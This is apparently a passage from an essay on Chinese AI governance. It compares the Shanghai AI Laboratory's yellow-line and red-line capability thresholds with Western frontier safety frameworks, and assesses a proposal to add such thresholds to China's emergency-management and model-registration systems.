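Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI wrote their framework as an example for developers. A *yellow line* is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches it should add protections and oversight before continuing. A *red line* marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or release.

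For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". That phrase alone does not specify how far barriers must fall to cross the line, but the framework attaches tests to it, including WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research tasks. American researchers led the development of both. Developers should also predict a model's abilities before training it, assess it before release and monitor it afterwards.

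The Shanghai framework keeps the core of a capability threshold. No Chinese regulation had combined the parts of such a threshold before. The framework's yellow line serves much the same purpose as the buffer in Anthropic's first policy. Shared benchmarks are good supporting evidence of transfer, although teams on both sides could have chosen them simply because few alternatives existed.

The thresholds' names may have local origins, since China's emergency warnings already use yellow and red, and officials have long spoken of a "red line" for the minimum area of farmland. Familiar terms would make an unfamiliar idea easier to accept, which is what Acharya means by grafting. But they don't change how the thresholds work, so the framework is a case of *emulation* rather than a hybrid. The idea could plausibly have arrived through Concordia AI, which works closely with foreign safety organisations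 and belongs to the Partnership on AI, an American nonprofit. Much of the evidence in English comes from Concordia's own account of Chinese policy. Concordia has an interest in showing that frontier safety matters in China, so its emphasis calls for some caution, though it freely reports evidence that points the other way.

At the first meeting of TC260's new AI working group, on 31 March 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen urged the group to anticipate frontier risks and explore mutual recognition of test results between countries (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*). This gives yellow and red lines a path into national standards. TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, included agent safety and the grading of applications, but not dangerous-capability thresholds.

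### A proposal to join the two systems

Zhang and colleagues, a team mostly from Chinese universities, want China to add frontier safety frameworks to its emergency system. They match the measures that developers and governments could take to each of the four phases:

| Phase | Examples of proposed measures | Found in developers' frameworks? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention and preparedness | Capability thresholds with safeguards planned for each | Yes, this is their core |
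| Monitoring and early warning | Regular dangerous-capability evaluations; watching for suspicious requests | Yes, the evaluations especially |
| Response and rescue | Suspending access to a dangerous model; reporting to regulators | Partly |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations without blame; revised policies; practice exercises | Partly, through policy updates |

The proposal would work through the existing registration system. A provider of a public AI service must document its training data and monitoring plans, then show that its model passes the 31 content and security checks. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety framework to the documents and a set of catastrophic-risk tests to the checks. At a minimum, the provider would have to name several thresholds above its current model's abilities and say what it would do at each. Regulators could let companies choose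 the thresholds, as California does, or set the safeguards themselves.

This would be *hybridization*, because a foreign threshold would gain a Chinese consequence if providers could not register a model without a satisfactory framework and test results. But this is a recommendation that no Chinese authority has adopted. The paper shows that the two systems could fit together, but not that anyone has combined them. It is better evidence that a transfer is being attempted, since the British-based ERA Fellowship and Centre for the Governance of AI supported two of its writers.

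The fit is weakest in the second phase. Zhang and colleagues compare capability tests to China's earthquake warning network, which detects an earthquake once it has started and warns people further away. A capability test is more like a geological survey, which finds that a city stands on a fault years before an earthquake happens. Emergency officials are used to acting on signs of an event, and would have to learn to act on a test score when nothing has gone wrong.

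Registration would also miss some of the most important models. It applies to services for the public, while the developers' frameworks can cover models still in training or used only inside the company. According to a *Science* article by Chinese legal experts, which Concordia AI summarises, China's rules exempt AI research and the open release of models. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. A developer can switch off its own service in the third phase, but it cannot recall the copies. Nearly all protection for these models therefore has to come before release. This strengthens the case for thresholds, but makes service registration a less suitable place to apply them.

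Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that thresholds only help with dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure, and that companies that test themselves may report too little. But current rules require even less. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that Chinese frontier regulation does not require regular red teaming and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reports to the government.

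New legislation could change this. In July 2026, China's planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI Law, and standards officials approved a project for a mandatory standard on AI agents, according to a weekly digest from a national research centre for industrial cybersecurity. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who led the drafting of one model AI law, wants later legislation to include a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. Zhou cites leading scientists' warnings about superintelligent systems and would set strict conditions on the power's use. This would give China a halt condition controlled by the government, whereas the companies' frameworks let the developer decide when to halt.
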